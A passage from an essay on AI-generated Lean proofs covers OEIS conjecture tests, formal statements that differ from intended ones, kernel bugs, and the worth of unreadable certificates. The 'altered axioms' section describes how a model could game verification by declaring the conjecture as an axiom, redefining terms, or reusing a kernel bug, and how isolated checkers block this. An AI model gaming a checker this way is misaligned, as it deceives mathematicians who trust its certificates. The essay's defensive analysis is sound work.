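The researchers had selected the nine problems from the full agent's successes, so the test could not identify problems that only the basic agent would have solved. This selection favours the full agent and makes the basic agent's result more impressive. The model mattered more than the surrounding system. Basic agents with two smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine, and AlphaProof by itself also solved none. Tsoukalas and his co-authors credit both better language models and the compiler's feedback.

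A later test on the same OEIS conjectures supports the same conclusion. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave newer models a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported the remaining budget. With at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492, more than three times as many as the full agent, at a similar cost per success. On a random subset of 100, a more elaborate harness with subagents and a persistent memory did no better, and access to 476,000 mathematics papers didn't help either.

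The comparison changes both the model and the harness, so it doesn't show that the simple loop was better. Adamczewski also used the translated statements without reviewing them. Some probably differ from the original conjectures, and those are likely easier to resolve, so fewer than 147 of the intended conjectures may have been settled. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians.

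Both systems could prove either a conjecture or its negation, which Adamczewski and Bloom note keeps a false conjecture solvable. This is like asking a model to "prove or disprove" a statement in the manual loop, except that the proof checker won't accept a bad proof of a false statement.

### When the statement is wrong

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, advises anyone who reads that a theorem "was checked in Lean" to ask first whether the formal statement matches the informal one. His example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

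That mistake is fairly harmless. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but no proof of it will compile. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement easier to prove. If somebody corrected Buzzard's example by requiring positive numbers but also accidentally assumed that a = b, the theorem would be easy to prove, because 2aⁿ is never the nth power of a whole number when n ≥ 3. The proof would compile, and Lean's output would not show that it covers only a special case.

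A loop increases the danger because it discards every failed attempt and stops at the first success. If some versions of a statement are accidentally easy to prove, those are the most likely to produce a certificate.

DeepMind's agent exposed two such problems. After it first solved Erdős Problems 125 and 741(i), the experts changed "density" to "lower density" in one and "upper density" in the other. The agent solved the corrected versions too. In another case, it proved a statement from Ben Green's list of open problems for real-valued functions. Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions, which compiling the proof could not have revealed. For that version, the researchers found a candidate counterexample numerically, and the agent proved that it worked.

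An expert can easily read the statement if it uses only familiar, carefully checked definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Other statements are much harder to read. Buzzard describes a formal proof, announced by the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that matter for the statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups.

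He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense for a classification, because leaving out a group would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But a proof wouldn't show that a statement had become too weak.

A formal proof has to set its definitions at the start, and a machine can choose the wrong ones. Mathematicians had trouble with definitions long before computers. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives the example of Euler's formula, by which a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities. The result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow centre, and mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the theorem covers.

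Another program cannot fully solve this problem. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that checking by machine whether a formal statement matches an informal question would require a formal version of the question, which someone would then have to check. The process ends only when a person judges that some piece of code means what mathematicians meant. Tests such as computing the first terms of a sequence can catch many mistakes, but a person must still make that final judgement.

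The Lean code may also prove less than the accompanying paper claims. One paper in OpenAI's October release announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but according to Buzzard the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. Even when the code and the paper state the same theorem, the written argument can be wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that no existing AI translator guarantees that a Lean proof follows the same reasoning as the prose. Readers who want to learn the method from the paper therefore can't rely on the Lean check to show that the written argument is correct.

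### Altered axioms and faulty checkers

Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles, and he recommends compiling it on one's own machine or asking a friend with a larger one. A team of Claude agents that Anthropic had formalise Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines of code. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, since unknown code could in theory delete his files, but his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores, where the code compiled.

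The Claude agents had also checked one another's statements, which raises the problem of shared errors again. These errors matter little in intermediate lemmas, because a misstated lemma can block the proof but cannot make Lean accept a false final theorem. A human still needs to read the final theorem's statement and its definitions.

Lean code can compile without proving anything of interest. Lean lets a user declare any claim as an axiom, so a file can declare the conjecture itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Le and Liberti's planned Lean step had a milder form of this weakness, since Codex could enter results from the web as axioms. A model could also redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial.

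Adamczewski's test shows how to block these routes. The model worked in one isolated environment, a second environment compiled its proof, and a third compared the result with a trusted copy of the statement. The checker rejected changed definitions and any axiom outside Lean's standard three. Lean's kernel is the small program that does the final check of a proof, and some advanced features of Lean can add material to a file without the kernel checking it. The checker therefore ran every part of the proof through the kernel again.

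A public project template on Reservoir, Lean's package index, offers similar protection by keeping the statements in a file named Challenge and the proofs in another named Solution. A program called Comparator then checks that the names and types match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. A person then needs to read only the short Challenge file, however long the Solution file is. The choice of checker can still change the result slightly. When Adamczewski rechecked all of Claude's submissions with Comparator, the number of successes fell from 147 to 144.

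All of this depends on the kernel being correct, and in 2026 people found several faults in it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used one to make a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's theorem appear as checked. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next one. DeMillo and Lipton also cite a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that the kernel accepted. Nanoda, a separately written checker, missed the error too, which shows that even formal checkers can have correlated errors.

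The Lean developers' main defence is to have many checkers. Lean (2026), a slide presentation on the system, lists versions of the kernel in three programming languages and invites anyone to submit another. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, puts the number at 36 by December in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. People used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

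Breitner had seen no AI agent exploit a Lean bug unprompted, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. An ordinary mistake in a proof is also unlikely to trigger such a bug. The risk would be greater in training, which would reward a model for reusing a bug it had found. But once a bug is discovered, every old proof can be run through a corrected checker, which takes computer time but no mathematicians. A fault in a language model's judgement is much harder to find and fix.

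### Certificates and understanding

Even if the statement is right and the checker is sound, DeMillo and Lipton ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton now describe a Lean certificate as a single bit, "verified" or "not verified", which gives a student no method to apply to another problem. In their view, an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof at all.

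The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of it, and that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody will learn number theory by reading that proof from start to finish. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* shares much of DeMillo and Lipton's concern, but accepts that it can be useful to know only whether a statement is true or false.

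DeMillo and Lipton see very little value in that use. Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they argue that the interesting ones would remain valid whatever the answer. They are right about the logic, but they undervalue the answer. If the hypothesis had been false, mathematicians could have concluded nothing definite about the actual prime numbers from those theorems. With the certificate, even people who never read the proof can take the theorems' conclusions as facts about primes.

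Their objection also gives no reason to prefer a model's review to Lean's, because "no errors found" from a fresh instance is a single bit too, and a much less reliable one. They defend human reading, and people who accept certificates can reply that Lean saves time for it. Tsoukalas and colleagues propose using formal verification to select the proofs that deserve a mathematician's attention.

The same researchers report that formal search improved their collaborators' understanding, even when the agent failed. Because Lean had confirmed the finished parts of a draft, the mathematicians could concentrate on the gaps. This is the developers' account of their own tool, without a comparison group. The benefit is plausible, though, because an expert reading a model's prose proof has to check every line.

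The benefit depends on someone reading the proof afterwards, and researchers may be getting less likely to do so. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns of "odorless" proofs from models trained only for formal correctness. Such proofs may look well written but lack the context and motivation that a human author tends to supply.

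Friedman takes a position between the two camps. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this an appeal to authority because he hasn't convinced himself of them by studying the argument. DeMillo and Lipton propose making that test public by submitting one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and sending someone who can explain it and answer questions from the floor. Abramov would probably struggle there, since part of the project's appeal for him was solving a problem without understanding its substance. His difficulty wouldn't be evidence against the theorem, but the audience would still have to work out for themselves why it is true.
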